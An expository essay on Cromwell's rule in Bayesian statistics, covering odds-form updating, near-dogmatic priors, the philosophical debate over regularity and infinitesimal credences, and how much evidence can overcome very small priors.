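# Cromwell's rule and priors so low that no evidence could move them

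## Bayes' rule in odds form and the rule named after Cromwell

Cromwell's rule is a principle of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. It says that a person should give a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 only to what logic settles, such as the truths of arithmetic. Every other claim, however far-fetched, should get a probability between 0 and 1. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be wrong. The rule is justified by arithmetic, because a probability that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence the person goes on to see.

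A related but less discussed problem is that a probability can be above zero and still so small that no evidence a person could realistically obtain would change what they do. In practice, that person is as hard to move as someone who started at zero, although they haven't broken Cromwell's rule. Distinguishing these two cases from each other, and from a low probability that someone has good reason to hold, takes a few definitions and some multiplication.

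### Odds and likelihood ratios

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The credence before considering a given piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after considering it is the posterior. The terms are relative to the evidence. Lindley (2000) remarks in *The philosophy of statistics* that the posterior from today's data is the prior for tomorrow's.

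Bayes' rule takes a person from prior to posterior. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 0.2 makes odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Even striking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable either way, because its ratio is 1.

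Alan Turing used this form of the rule in his wartime codebreaking and called it the factor principle. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a declassified manuscript, Turing (2015) illustrates the principle by calculating the probability that a man who died in his bed died of heart failure. He supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in bed, and that a quarter of other men do, though he concedes that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". The prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, which is 8/3. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 2 to 3. The evidence therefore raises the probability of heart failure from 20% to 40%, which still leaves it less likely than not.

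### Evidence that adds up

Turing then supplies two more facts. The man's father died of heart failure, as did the fathers of two fifths of heart-failure victims and a sixth of other men. His bedroom was on the ground floor, which is true of half the victims and a twentieth of other men. The new likelihood ratios are 12/5 and 10. Multiplying them by the earlier ratio gives 64, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become 16 to 1.

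Multiplication gets tedious with many pieces of evidence, so Turing took logarithms and added them instead. His unit, the ban, was named after the town of Banbury and represents a factor of ten in the odds. For convenience, he counted in tenths of a ban, or decibans. A bit represents a factor of two, so a ban is about 3.3 bits.

| | Ratio | Powers of ten | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1/4 | −0.602 | −2.00 |
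| Died in bed | 8/3 | 0.426 | 1.42 |
| Father died of heart failure | 12/5 | 0.380 | 1.26 |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 10 | 1.000 | 3.32 |
| Posterior odds | 16 | 1.204 | 4.00 |

Turing says that adding is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. This condition is easy to break. If a weak heart had made the stairs too much for the man, and men who sleep downstairs are also more likely to die in bed, then the sum counts part of the evidence twice.

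The logarithmic scale also suits very small probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, one in a thousand and one in a million are both hard to tell from 0. In log-odds, where even odds are zero, they are about −3 and −6 in base 10, or −10 and −20 in bits. To reach the same posterior, someone who starts at one in a million needs about ten more bits of evidence than someone who starts at one in a thousand, which means a likelihood ratio about a thousand times as large.

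### Why 0 and 1 never move

A credence of zero means odds of 0 to 1, and multiplying zero by any finite number still gives zero. A credence of 1 is equally immovable, since the negation then has a credence of zero. In logarithms, the two extremes lie infinitely far out, so no finite sum of evidence leads to them or back from them, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of a person who is certain that Jupiter has no moons. They have no reason to look through a telescope, and if they do look, they will probably dismiss the bright spots as an optical illusion.

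A hypothesis can justifiably reach zero probability only when something it rules out is observed. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) restates Cromwell's rule and adds that it covers only probabilities, so a hypothesis may still give some observation a likelihood of zero. For example, a two-headed coin cannot land tails, so a single tail permanently reduces the probability that the coin has two heads to zero. Even then, a careful person would allow a small chance that they misread the coin.

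A prior can also be zero without anyone choosing it. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, revisits Pierre-Simon Laplace's problem of how probable it is that the sun will always rise, given *n* sunrises in a row. Laplace treated the long-run frequency of sunrises as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and spread his prior evenly over that range. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. But an even spread gives every single point a probability of zero, so the claim that the sun *always* rises starts at zero and stays there. In 1939 Harold Jeffreys proposed putting half of the prior on a frequency of exactly 1. An unbroken run of *n* sunrises is *n* + 1 times as probable under this law as under the even spread, so after 9,999 mornings the odds on the law are 10,000 to 1. Costa fairly objects that Jeffreys's choice of one half is arbitrary,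 but any positive share would have let the evidence count.

People may not behave this way. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, report two simple decision-making experiments whose results seem inconsistent with the rule, and they propose a calculus borrowed from quantum mechanics in which a prior of zero can change. Cases like these may also have a more ordinary explanation, since people who call something impossible often mean that it is too unlikely to bother with. If so, a stated zero is only weak evidence that a person would ignore evidence, and it is necessary to see how they respond to some before drawing conclusions.

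### Cromwell's letter and Lindley's rule

In the summer of 1650, Cromwell was camped with an English army outside Edinburgh. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, he was trying to persuade the Kirk, the Church of Scotland, to stop supporting Charles II. On 3 August he wrote from Musselburgh to the Kirk's General Assembly, and the letter was published in London that year as *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*.

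The full letter, reprinted online as *Oliver Cromwell on Possibly Being Wrong*, is angrier than its famous sentence. Cromwell accused the ministers of hiding his army's papers from their own people, and said that the Kirk's papers circulated freely among his soldiers. He complained that the ministers had established themselves "upon the Word of God" and asked whether everything they said was therefore infallible. Then he begged them, "in the bowels of Christ", to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Later writers often add a "that" to the phrase. Cromwell did little to apply this advice to himself. In the same letter, he wrote that he was confident God would soon show whose side He was on. The armies met at Dunbar a month later.

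The name of the rule dates back to at least 1980, although many writers trace it to the 1991 edition of Lindley's textbook *Making Decisions*. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, a paper for a symposium in Lisbon, Lindley (1980) noted that the usual axioms allow a person to assign a possibility zero probability and then disregard all evidence for it. He considered this unreasonably rigid. He proposed an additional requirement that, when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero, and suggested naming it after Cromwell.

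Lindley also saw that a model can contain a prior of zero that is easy to miss. Suppose a scientist treats a long string of ones and zeros as the tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. The reasoning is consistent, but a colleague would call it unscientific. Allowing for a biased coin fixes this problem, but the improved model fails on a string that strictly alternates. Because half the digits are ones, it again predicts an even chance. Each such model gives zero probability to patterns that the next, more general model allows. Lindley's advice was to keep using simple models but be ready to drop them when the data look wrong.

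Lindley also wanted the rule because it lets evidence resolve disagreements. Suppose two scientists have credences of 10% and 90% in a claim, and an experiment produces a result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in its favour. If they agree on that ratio, their credences rise to about 99.1% and 99.99%, so they nearly agree. If the sceptic had started at zero, no experiment could have changed that credence.

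Cromwell's rule does not apply to claims that logic can settle. Lindley's example was the millionth digit of pi, whose value a long and accurate calculation can establish for certain, though people and computers both make mistakes in calculating. Twenty years later he wrote the exemption into the rule itself, stating that the probability of a claim, given what one knows, equals 1 only if the claim follows logically from that knowledge. *Logical Induction* (2016) considers extending the rule so that a reasoner also avoids 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved, but shows that its own idealised reasoners do not meet this condition. The exemption hardly matters for claims about the world, because logic alone does not settle them.

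### Is one in a million enough?

Lindley's best-known illustration, from *Making Decisions*, uses the old joke that the moon is made of green cheese. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces the passage, in which he tells the reader to leave a little probability for this being true, which "can be as small as 1 in a million". Otherwise, he says, the reader would remain unconvinced even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

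Lindley's prior of one in a million was a sensible choice, because a likelihood ratio of a million brings it to even odds, and evidence that strong is not unusual. Turing describes a case from codebreaking in which three messages of a new kind arrive, each with the letter V in 17th place and G in 18th. Using what he admitted were guesses, he put the prior probability that this was a rule of the cipher at about 1 in 5,000,000. If there is no rule and the letters are random, the chance of finding VG there in all three messages is 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. The posterior odds are therefore about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. Three short messages were enough to overturn a prior five times smaller than Lindley's, although Turing warned that the calculation considers only two possibilities and that other theories could account for the same letters.

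If the prior is instead 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the messages stay the same, the evidence still raises the odds by about 8.5 powers of ten, but the log-odds end up at −91.5 and the codebreaker still dismisses the claim. Neither prior breaks Cromwell's rule. Lindley was right that, once a true claim has some positive probability, data can "eventually" make it almost certain. But that could take any length of time, and people have to act before it happens. Basieva and colleagues likewise say that a hypothesis with a very low prior needs a tremendous amount of new evidence to become highly probable.

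A prior like the codebreaker's second one is near-dogmatic: positive, but so small that even the best evidence to be had would leave the posterior too low to affect any decision that turns on the claim. Two quantities fix where this begins. One is the attainable likelihood ratio, the largest that evidence a person could really obtain would supply. The other is the threshold, the odds at which the person would start to act differently. A prior is near-dogmatic when

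prior odds × attainable likelihood ratio < threshold odds

No fixed number separates a near-dogmatic prior from a merely low one, because the boundary depends on the evidence attainable and the loss at stake. Suppose a precaution costs £1 and would prevent a loss of £1,000 if the claim is true. By expected cost, it is worth buying once the credence passes 1 in 1,000. Someone who starts at Lindley's one in a million, and can hope for evidence with a likelihood ratio of at most 100, will get no further than 1 in 10,000 and will never buy, so their prior is near-dogmatic for that purchase. If a better instrument raises the attainable ratio to 10,000, the credence can reach 1 in 100 and the same prior is merely low. It is also merely low if the attainable ratio stays at 100 but the loss rises to £100,000, because the precaution is then worth buying at 1 in 100,000.

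Scientists face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence to require. Particle physicists' standard for announcing the Higgs boson was a result five standard deviations from what would be expected by chance. A questioner on the blog Error Statistics argues that such a strict standard makes sense only if the particle was extremely improbable beforehand or a false announcement would be a disaster, and doubts that either was the case.

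The remaining questions are whether rationality requires giving every possibility a positive probability, how much evidence is available to someone who starts with a very low one, and what effect that evidence has if they can explain it another way or never look for it. Some very low probabilities are well founded, so a test for immovable beliefs must not flag them. Such a test is hardest to apply to unresolved disputes, such as the one between people who put the risk from advanced AI near zero and people who put the chance of making it safe near zero.

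## Should every possibility get a positive probability?

Lindley proposed his rule in 1980 only for quantities that can take finitely many values. Philosophers have debated a norm without that limit, called regularity, under which a rational person gives every possible claim a credence above zero. Alan Hájek's lecture *Staying Regular?* lists fourteen defenders, including Harold Jeffreys and David Lewis, though Hájek himself rejects the norm. Some defenders support it for Lindley's reason, that it seems to keep people open to evidence. But even if rationality requires regularity, a person who satisfies it may not be open to evidence.

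### What counts as possible

How much the norm demands depends on what "possible" means. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* compares the main versions. Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap meant logical possibility, so only a contradiction may get a credence of zero. Lindley's rule is close to theirs because it exempts what logic settles. Lewis meant metaphysical possibility, which covers every way the world could have been. For Robert Stalnaker, a claim is possible if it fits with what the person knows. Hájek thinks the most plausible version uses doxastic possibility, which covers whatever the person has not ruled out.

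All of these versions have awkward consequences. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, but Hájek sees nothing irrational in giving it a credence of zero. Lewis's version requires a positive credence that no thinking thing exists, though anyone who considers the question can rule that out. It is also too permissive if, as many philosophers hold, water could not have been anything other than H₂O, because it then lets a person be certain of that formula before doing any chemistry.

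The versions based on knowledge or belief are even more permissive. Tang's example is the claim that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. Someone who believes this has, in one sense, ruled out a collision, so the belief version allows them to be certain that there was none. If ruling a claim out means giving it a credence of zero, the norm is impossible to break, because giving a claim zero credence makes it impossible for that person. Tang proposes that a person should be certain of a claim only if reasoning alone shows that they could not be both certain of it and wrong. This allows them to be certain that they exist, but not that there was no asteroid. For ordinary claims about the world, Tang's version gives the same answer as the logical one, and it avoids most of the odd cases.

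### The betting argument

In 1955, Shimony and Kemeny each published betting arguments about a property that Carnap later called strict coherence. A person has this property if their credences never commit them to a set of bets that might lose money and cannot make any. Shimony argued that strict coherence requires regularity, and Kemeny argued that regularity is enough for it.

The argument assumes that the person who is certain Jupiter has no moons regards a bet as fair when its price equals the stake multiplied by their credence. For a bet that pays £1 if Jupiter has moons, that price is £0, so they should be willing to sell the bet for nothing. They would then lose £1 if Jupiter has moons and gain nothing if it has none. The argument also assumes that no rational person regards a bet as fair if they might lose it and cannot win. It follows that no rational person has a credence of zero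 in anything possible.

The argument also applies to people who never explicitly assign a probability of zero. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, a blog post on formal philosophy, considers someone who is exactly as confident that tomorrow will be rainy as that it will be both rainy and hot. Suppose both credences are 50%. This person will sell a £10 bet on rain for £5 and buy a £10 bet on rain and heat for £5. They break even if the day is dry, or if it is rainy and hot. If it is rainy and cool, they lose £10. Their credences imply a probability of zero for a cool, rainy day, even though they may never have considered one.

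Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects the first premise. A rational person should welcome any bet priced better than their credence implies, but at exactly that price other considerations can break the tie. For example, selling the bet on Jupiter's moons for nothing could lose money and could not make any, so a person can refuse to sell it and still have a credence of zero. This doesn't undermine the standard betting argument for the laws of probability, in which a person who breaks those laws faces a certain loss, because some of that loss remains even if each price moves slightly in the person's favour.

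Raising the stakes does not make the argument work. Timothy Williamson imagined a person who is so certain of a claim that they agree, for a penny, to be tortured if it is false. That looks mad, but Easwaran replies that someone with a credence just short of 1 should accept the same deal, so the example counts against near-certainty as well as certainty. For any real stakes, someone with a sufficiently small credence should make the same bets as someone with a credence of zero. A person's bets can therefore show that their credence is very low without showing that it is zero.

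Tang also points out that the bet is dangerous only if the person can hold the credence and lose. Someone who bets that they exist cannot do both, so the betting argument supports Tang's version of the norm better than Shimony's.

### Learning and stubbornness

Lewis gave two arguments in 1980 that do not depend on betting. The first starts from the idea that a person could learn any claim they have not ruled out. When they learn a claim B, they should replace their credence in every other claim A with their conditional credence in A given B, which is how probable A is on the supposition that B is true. The textbook formula is

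P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If a person gives B a credence of zero and then learns B, the updating formula divides by zero and leaves them without any credences at all. Learning something should not have that result, so Lewis concluded that every possible claim needs a positive credence.

The weak point is the textbook formula for conditional probability, which divides by P(B) and so is undefined when P(B) is zero. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi both developed theories that treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. Their theories keep the rule that P(A given B) multiplied by P(B) equals P(A and B), which can hold when P(B) is zero because both sides are then zero. Hájek gives a simple reason to prefer such a theory. Suppose a dart lands at random on the line from 0 to 1. Given that it lands on exactly ½, the probability that it lands on ½ is 1, but the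 textbook formula gives 0/0.

Lewis's other argument is the one closest to Cromwell's rule. A person who starts with a credence of zero, he wrote, "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Brian Skyrms made the same point in the same year. Easwaran lays out the reasoning as follows:

1. If A has a credence of zero, then so does the combination of A with any evidence B.
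2. A person who learns B replaces their credence in A with their conditional credence in A given B.
3. The textbook formula defines that conditional credence, so it is either zero or undefined.
4. The person will therefore never have a high credence in A, whatever they learn.
5. For any possible claim, there is some evidence that would give a reasonable person a high credence in it.
6. A reasonable person therefore never gives a possible claim a credence of zero.

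The idea of open-mindedness enters at step 5, and the other steps are arithmetic. We will first look at what regularity is supposed to do for disagreements between people and at the cases where it seems impossible to satisfy, and then turn to Easwaran's answer.

### When opinions merge

Lindley hoped that evidence would bring people with different priors together. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to support this hope. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. The theorem requires, first, that if one of them gives an event probability zero, the other does too. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity, and Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe it as agreement about which events are possible. The second requirement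 is that their probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of the events' separate probabilities.

Under these conditions, the largest gap between the two people's credences about the future shrinks towards zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the condition can hold in only one direction. If everything that has zero probability for Ann also has zero probability for Bob, then Bob can be certain that their forecasts will merge. Ann can be certain of this only if the reverse also holds.

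The theorem supports regularity less than it first appears to. It requires the two people to give zero probability to the same possibilities, but there can be a great many of these. Their predictions can also stay apart even if both people give a positive probability to everything they could ever observe. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair and Bob is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability, but Ann will always give heads a probability of 50% on the next toss, and Bob will always give it 60%. The zeros they disagree on concern the long run, because Ann is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at one half and Bob gives that a probability of zero.

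The theorem also puts no limit on how long merging takes. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that a finite amount of shared evidence need not bring people closer and can drive them apart. In one of their examples, two people agree that a coin is fair, but one gives an unrelated claim 10% and the other gives it 90%. Both then give 50% to the claim that either the coin lands heads and the unrelated claim is true, or it lands tails and the unrelated claim is false. When they see the coin land heads, both update correctly, and one drops to 10% while the other rises to 90%. Nielsen and Stewart also prove that under a weaker condition than absolute continuity, a person can be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or polarise, even with unlimited evidence.

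### Darts, coins and infinitesimals

The main objection to regularity is that some possible claims seem unable to have a positive probability. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. A vertical strip down the centre that is one hundredth of the board's width has a probability of 1/100, so the line at the middle of the strip must have less. The same argument works for a strip of any width, however narrow. The probability of hitting the line is therefore smaller than any positive real number, even though the dart could hit it. The same reasoning applies to a fair coin landing heads on every toss forever, which is less probable than heads on the first *n* tosses (1/2ⁿ), however large *n* is. Easwaran adds a more realistic example, the exact value of a physical constant that measurement has narrowed only to a range.

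Most points on a line must get probability zero, even if the points are not all equally likely. At most ten separate outcomes can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Going through these groups in order would list every outcome with a positive probability, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the points on a line.

Lewis and Skyrms responded by adding new numbers. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson had shown how to extend the real numbers to a larger system, the hyperreals, which obeys the same rules of arithmetic. The hyperreals include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg then showed how to give every point on a line segment an infinitesimal probability. Such probabilities are not countably additive, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins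 no longer applies as they proved it.

Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not solve the problem of the endless run of heads. Let *p* be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss. The tosses are independent, so *p* is half the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. But those later tosses are also an endless series with a fair coin, and they differ from the full series only in starting one toss later. If their probability of all landing heads is also *p*, then *p* = *p*/2. The only solution is zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

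Defenders of regularity deny that the two probabilities must be equal. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, repeats the objection that the two events differ in structure, contrary to Williamson's assumption. Only one endless sequence has heads on every toss, but two have heads from the second toss onwards, because the first toss can land either way. Howson argues that reformulating the argument in terms of shifting the whole series by one toss fails too. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that the technical objections do not work. This reply leaves defenders of regularity with the uncomfortable option of accepting that starting the tosses a second later changes the probability of an endless run of heads.

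In *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, Parker also describes a problem that needs only one throw of a dart. Suppose a line runs from the centre of a round board to its edge, a second line lies one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, a third lies one radian beyond that, and so on for ever. No number of these turns adds up to a whole number of revolutions, so no two lines coincide. Turning the entire set by one radian moves every line to the position of the next, which leaves the original set without its first line. A regular probability must give the missing part a positive probability, so the dart is less likely to hit the turned set than the original, although the two differ only by a rotation.

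A defender could reply that the turned set is part of the original and should be less probable. Parker answers this with a similar construction on a line segment. He cuts the sets into pieces and obtains two that have the same shape and do not overlap, but a regular probability must give them different values. No regular credence can therefore treat all positions on a symmetrical target alike, however little the person knows about who is throwing. This is true whichever numbers serve as probabilities, so adding more infinitesimals cannot help.

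### Running out of numbers

Regularity also faces a problem of size. Alexander Pruss (2013), in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality*, proves that no fixed system of numbers, even one containing infinitesimals, is large enough to make every set of outcomes regular. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, had already sketched the reasoning. If the outcomes are arranged in some order, each outcome has a corresponding claim that the actual result comes earlier in the order. Each claim covers everything the previous ones covered and something more, so under regularity its probability must be strictly higher. There must then be at least as many different probabilities as outcomes. Since there is always a larger set of outcomes than any given system of numbers, every system is too small for some set of outcomes.

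Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, replies that these arguments misunderstand the role of numbers. He argues that because numbers are used to measure probabilities, it makes sense to choose them to suit the outcomes, and a big enough system of numbers always exists. Hájek had compared the dispute to an arms race, in which one side adds outcomes and the other adds numbers. Hájek objects that the standard axioms fix the numbers first, and asks what the addition rule would look like if the numbers varied from case to case. Hofweber's reply is a good answer to Pruss, whose theorem leaves a regular assignment available for any particular set of outcomes, but not to Parker, whose result applies whichever numbers one chooses.

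Easwaran raises a different objection to infinitesimal credences, that no physical being could have them. He assumes that the physical facts fix a person's credences, and that ordinary real numbers are enough to describe those facts. Some rule would then have to map real numbers to a particular infinitesimal. Standard set theory cannot prove that such a rule exists without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without saying how to construct them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between a person's brain and their beliefs is that complicated. He acknowledges that this argument depends on contestable claims about physics and the mind.

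### Having no probability at all

A person can also violate regularity without giving any claim a credence of zero, by not assigning any credence to a possible claim. Hájek distinguishes three ways a person can take account of a possibility: recognising it as possible, assigning it a probability, and assigning it a positive probability. A person is regular only if they assign a positive probability to everything they recognise as possible.

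Hájek gives several examples of possibilities that may rationally have no probability. Some sets of points on the dartboard are so irregular that they have no area under the usual measure, so the chance of hitting one is undefined. Several philosophers also hold that people deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to their own choices, although an onlooker can. Hájek admits that these examples are controversial, but he needs only the claim that such gaps are sometimes permissible. Pruss adds that the existence of anything like regular probabilities implies enough of the axiom of choice to prove the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one ball is taken apart and reassembled into two balls of the same size. The paradox implies that some sets have no size.

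Outside mathematics, probabilities are probably most often missing because people refuse to give a number. Someone who calls a claim too speculative to have a probability has not broken Cromwell's rule the way someone with a credence of zero has. But Bayes' rule works by multiplying prior odds, and this person has none, so evidence cannot update their credence unless they are willing to form one when the evidence arrives.

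### The cost of giving regularity up

Rejecting regularity also causes problems. If hitting the centre line of a dartboard and 0 = 1 both have probability zero, their probabilities do not show that only the first is possible. Hájek applies this to a choice between two options. One pays a million dollars if the dart lands on exactly ½, and the other pays nothing whatever happens. Both have an expected value of zero, but the first is clearly better, since it might pay and cannot lose. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek argues that regularity also conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. The standard theory therefore has a problem whether or not it includes regularity.

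Easwaran proposes that a complete description of a person's beliefs includes the possibilities they recognise and their conditional credences, as well as their unconditional ones. If either the dart hit the centre line or 0 = 1, then it is certain that the dart hit the line. In that sense, the person is more confident that the dart hit the line than that 0 = 1. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to proposals of this kind. They correctly rank possible events above impossible ones, but give wrong results in other cases.

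A later result makes the choice sharper. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that four claims cannot all be true:

- Rational credences are ordinary real numbers.
- Only a person's credences, conditional or not, and the relations between sets of outcomes determine which of two events they are more confident in.
- If one event has a higher conditional credence than another, given that at least one of them happens, then the person is more confident in it.
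- In a lottery with a ticket for every whole number, there are two particular ways of ranking the events, and some rational person could hold each.

Thong notes that various philosophers have defended versions of the first three, and regards the fourth as at least plausible. Anyone who rejects regularity in Easwaran's way has to give up one of the four. Pruss (2025) defends the claim in the title of *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities*, which gives further reason to doubt that conditional credences can do what positive probabilities would have done.

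A more modest approach accepts less than complete regularity. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) points out that endless coin tosses and infinitely precise spinners do not come up in scientific practice. Some zero-probability events do, and for those he recommends keeping ordinary probabilities and choosing an assignment that preserves "enough" regularity. Jeffreys applied the same general idea much earlier, when he gave a positive probability to a single point on the continuum in his treatment of the sunrise problem.

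### Why infinitesimals do not make a person open-minded

The stubbornness argument, which is about what happens when evidence arrives, still needs an answer. Easwaran rejects its third step, the textbook formula. If conditional probability is basic, a person can have a credence of zero in A and still have a high credence in A given B, as long as B also has a credence of zero. Suppose they learn that the dart landed on one of two exact points. They had given each point a credence of zero, but can now give each one half.

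According to Easwaran, the argument fails whether or not people can learn claims to which they gave a credence of zero. If they can, the third step is false, because the textbook formula does not cover every case of learning. A defender may suggest that they cannot, because human observation is always a little imprecise. But then no evidence could ever show that the dart hit a particular point, so it is not stubborn to go on disbelieving that it did. The fifth step is then false, because it assumed that suitable evidence exists for every possible claim.

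It may still seem strange that only evidence with zero credence can support a claim with zero credence. Easwaran answers that infinitesimals have the same problem. Learning B can multiply the credence in A by at most 1/P(B), because the probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of A. If A has an infinitesimal prior and B had a prior of one in a thousand, the credence in A can rise at most a thousandfold, which leaves it infinitesimal. The same is true for any evidence with an ordinary positive probability, however small, so only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal or zero probability could make A credible.

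Multiplying infinitesimal prior odds by any ordinary likelihood ratio gives infinitesimal posterior odds. A person with such a prior satisfies regularity but is exactly as unresponsive to ordinary evidence as someone who started at zero. They are worse off than the codebreaker with a prior of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which finitely many ordinary observations could in principle overcome. Lewis and Skyrms wanted regularity partly to rule out stubbornness, but a person can be stubborn in this way with the infinitesimal priors they used to save regularity. Even a person whose priors are ordinary positive numbers may fail to learn if they explain the evidence away.

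Easwaran's dilemma defends a credence of zero only where suitable evidence cannot arrive or would itself have a credence of zero. It does not defend someone who is certain that Jupiter has no moons. That person could see bright spots through a telescope, and would give some positive probability to seeing them, if only because lenses can be faulty. After seeing them, the person would still have a credence of zero in the moons on every theory of conditional probability that Easwaran discusses, so Lewis's accusation of stubbornness is fair in this case.

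### Finitely many possibilities

All the cases that seem to force a probability of zero involve infinitely many outcomes. With finitely many, regularity is easy to satisfy. A person can give each of six possibilities a credence of one sixth, or choose any other positive values that add up to 1. Symmetry causes no trouble either, because Parker's construction needs a set that a rotation turns into a smaller part of itself, and no finite set can do that. Even infinitely many outcomes can all get positive probabilities if they can be listed, for example ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, unless they all have to be equally likely.

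Parker considers the objection that his examples are unrealistic, since no one can measure where a dart lands with infinite precision. He concedes that this may be so, but points out that defenders of regularity introduced infinitesimals to deal with just such examples. Without these examples, ordinary positive numbers would be enough.

Most factual disputes are about much coarser claims. A coarse claim covers many detailed outcomes, and it can have a substantial probability even if each of those outcomes has probability zero. The dart has an even chance of landing on the left half of the board, although its chance of hitting any particular point there is zero. The claim that an asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE is coarse because asteroids of many sizes could make it true, on any day of that year and at any place. The claim and its negation are only two possibilities, and the mathematics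 allows a person to give both a positive credence.

The universal law "the sun will always rise" was a single point in Laplace's model, even though it sounds like a coarse claim. It therefore had probability zero, which is why Jeffreys had to change the model. Someone who gives the asteroid zero probability cannot justify that with a model of this kind or with the paradoxes of infinite dartboards. If geologists found a crater and reliably dated it to 400 BCE, this person would have to conclude that the dating was wrong or that something other than an asteroid had made the crater.

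## How much evidence a tiny prior needs and how much can arrive

Someone who gives the asteroid of 400 BCE a credence of one in a billion, instead of zero, needs a likelihood ratio of about a billion to reach even odds. Fifteen independent observations can supply it if each is four times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, since 4¹⁵ is about 1.07 billion. Four more such observations raise the credence above 99%. The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks.

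| Prior odds | Bits needed for even odds | Observations with a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 15 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 | 167 |

Even the codebreaker who started at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would need only 167 observations of this modest kind, so a small prior is not an obstacle by itself as long as independent observations keep arriving.

### What a stranger's name is worth

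People can overcome tiny priors in seconds. In *Strong evidence is common*, Xu recalls telling someone that his name was Mark Xu. He puts the prior odds of a person having that name at 1 to 1,000,000, which he calls generous, and guesses that the listener would afterwards have bet at 20 to 1 that the same name was on his driving licence. Hearing his name therefore provided evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. Xu finds that many ordinary events, such as reading on Wikipedia that a city is the capital of a country, also provide evidence with very large likelihood ratios.

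The ratio is this large even though people sometimes lie about their names. Suppose one person in twenty gives a false name, and one in a million of those liars chooses "Mark Xu". Someone who isn't Mark Xu then has a 1 in 20 million chance of giving that name, while the real Mark Xu gives it 95% of the time. The ratio is 19 million, which turns prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 into posterior odds of 19 to 1. A source that is wrong 5% of the time can supply this much evidence because its errors are spread over a million names.

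Evidence is much weaker when errors concentrate on one answer. A commenter on Xu's post imagines him introducing himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. If one liar in a thousand would choose that name, the likelihood ratio falls to 19,000, and a listener who started at one in a million ends up at about 2%. The commenter borrows the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and "fishy" claims, which people would quite often make even if they were false. *Weak evidence is common*, a reply to Xu written partly as a parody, gives the example of someone who answers "no" when asked whether they are evil. An evil person would say the same, so the answer provides about one bit of evidence at most.

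Some of Xu's other examples are shakier. He suggests that a person might easily find enough evidence to be 50% sure they are among the top 1% of stock traders. One reader thought a year of excellent returns would be enough. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, objected that markets often stay in one regime for a long time, so a strategy can do well all year and perform no better than average the next. Its good months are therefore not independent, and multiplying their ratios would break Turing's condition.

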